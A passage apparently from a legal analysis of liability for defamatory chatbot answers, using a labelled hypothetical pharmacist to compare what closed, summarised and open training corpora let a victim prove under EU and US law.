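A developer that has published its filters and tests can also use them in court to prove that it took care, while a closed company has to ask the judge to trust records that nobody saw before the lawsuit. Courts could strengthen the incentive to publish by treating good documentation as evidence of reasonable care. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into a commercial chatbot, the victim can sue the company but not the volunteers who made the model.

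None of these replies fully answers the objection. In an ordinary American negligence case, the claimant still has to prove the cause, and a searchable corpus makes that easier. Publishing the exact filters may also help propagandists get around them. A sensible compromise would be to publish the list of domains and a general account of the filtering, and let courts or accredited researchers inspect the rest.

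### One accusation, three kinds of corpus

In 2019 a conspiracy forum accused Marta Keller, a hypothetical pharmacist in Hamburg, of replacing children's vaccines with poison on behalf of a secret society. In 2027 a neighbour asks a newly released chatbot, with web search turned off, whether Keller's pharmacy is safe. The chatbot repeats the accusation as fact, and the neighbour sends Keller a screenshot.

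If Keller mainly wants the chatbot to stop, she can bring a claim like Campact's without the corpus. She has to show that the chatbot made the statement and that it was about her. Under the Hamburg court's reasoning, the company adopted the statement by presenting it as its chatbot's answer, and it would have to prove the accusation was true. In the United States, she would usually have to prove it was false, and perhaps that the company was at fault. If she wants damages, the most useful evidence is probably the logs, which show how many other people got the same answer.

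If she becomes seriously depressed and a doctor diagnoses it, she could also bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, but she would still have to persuade the court that the chatbot's answer was more than information. If she accuses the company of choosing its training data carelessly, the kind of corpus matters a great deal.

| Corpus | What Keller can find out before suing | What she still needs from the company |
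|---|---|---|
| Closed | How often the chatbot repeats the accusation when asked | Whether the forum was in the corpus, how the company filtered it, any earlier complaints, and the logs |
| Summarised | That the company used Common Crawl and "community" sites, and perhaps the forum's name | Whether the pages about her survived the filters, any earlier complaints, and the logs |
| Open | Every page about her, and the filters it passed | Any earlier complaints, the later training and instructions if they are secret, and the logs |

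If the corpus is closed, Keller can begin by questioning the chatbot herself. Suppose it makes the accusation in 12 of 200 fresh conversations and repeats details that appear only on the forum. This is good evidence that the model learned the story somewhere, because it is very unlikely to invent the same secret society by chance. The evidence may be enough to make a claim under the directive plausible, and her lawyer can then ask the court to order the company to search the corpus for her name. If the company refuses to comply with the order, the court presumes that the chatbot is defective. In an American negligence case, she would usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before she could demand the same search.

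A summary gives her a better idea of where to look. If it lists Common Crawl and the version used, she can check whether the archive had copied the forum by then. A match would show that the company had access to the pages, though its filters may have removed them. If the summary lists the forum among the domains the company crawled, she can ask right away what the company knew about it. Summaries as vague as those for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 would leave her only slightly better off than a closed corpus would.

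If the corpus were open, she could search it for her name in an afternoon. Suppose she finds 140 pages, 130 of them from the forum. An expert could then use tracing methods to estimate how much the forum pages contributed to the model's output. If the details that match the output appear nowhere else in the corpus, she has a strong case that the forum was the source.

Keller would still have to prove that the developer was careless, and the open corpus may help the developer on this point. It might show that the developer excluded every site on several lists of known hate forums and that this forum was on none of them. Few people would expect a developer to find 140 pages about one pharmacist among billions. But once Keller complains and encloses the screenshot, the developer can search for her name, correct the chatbot and check its answers. If the chatbot still repeats the accusation a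 month later, she will hardly need the corpus to show that the developer was careless.
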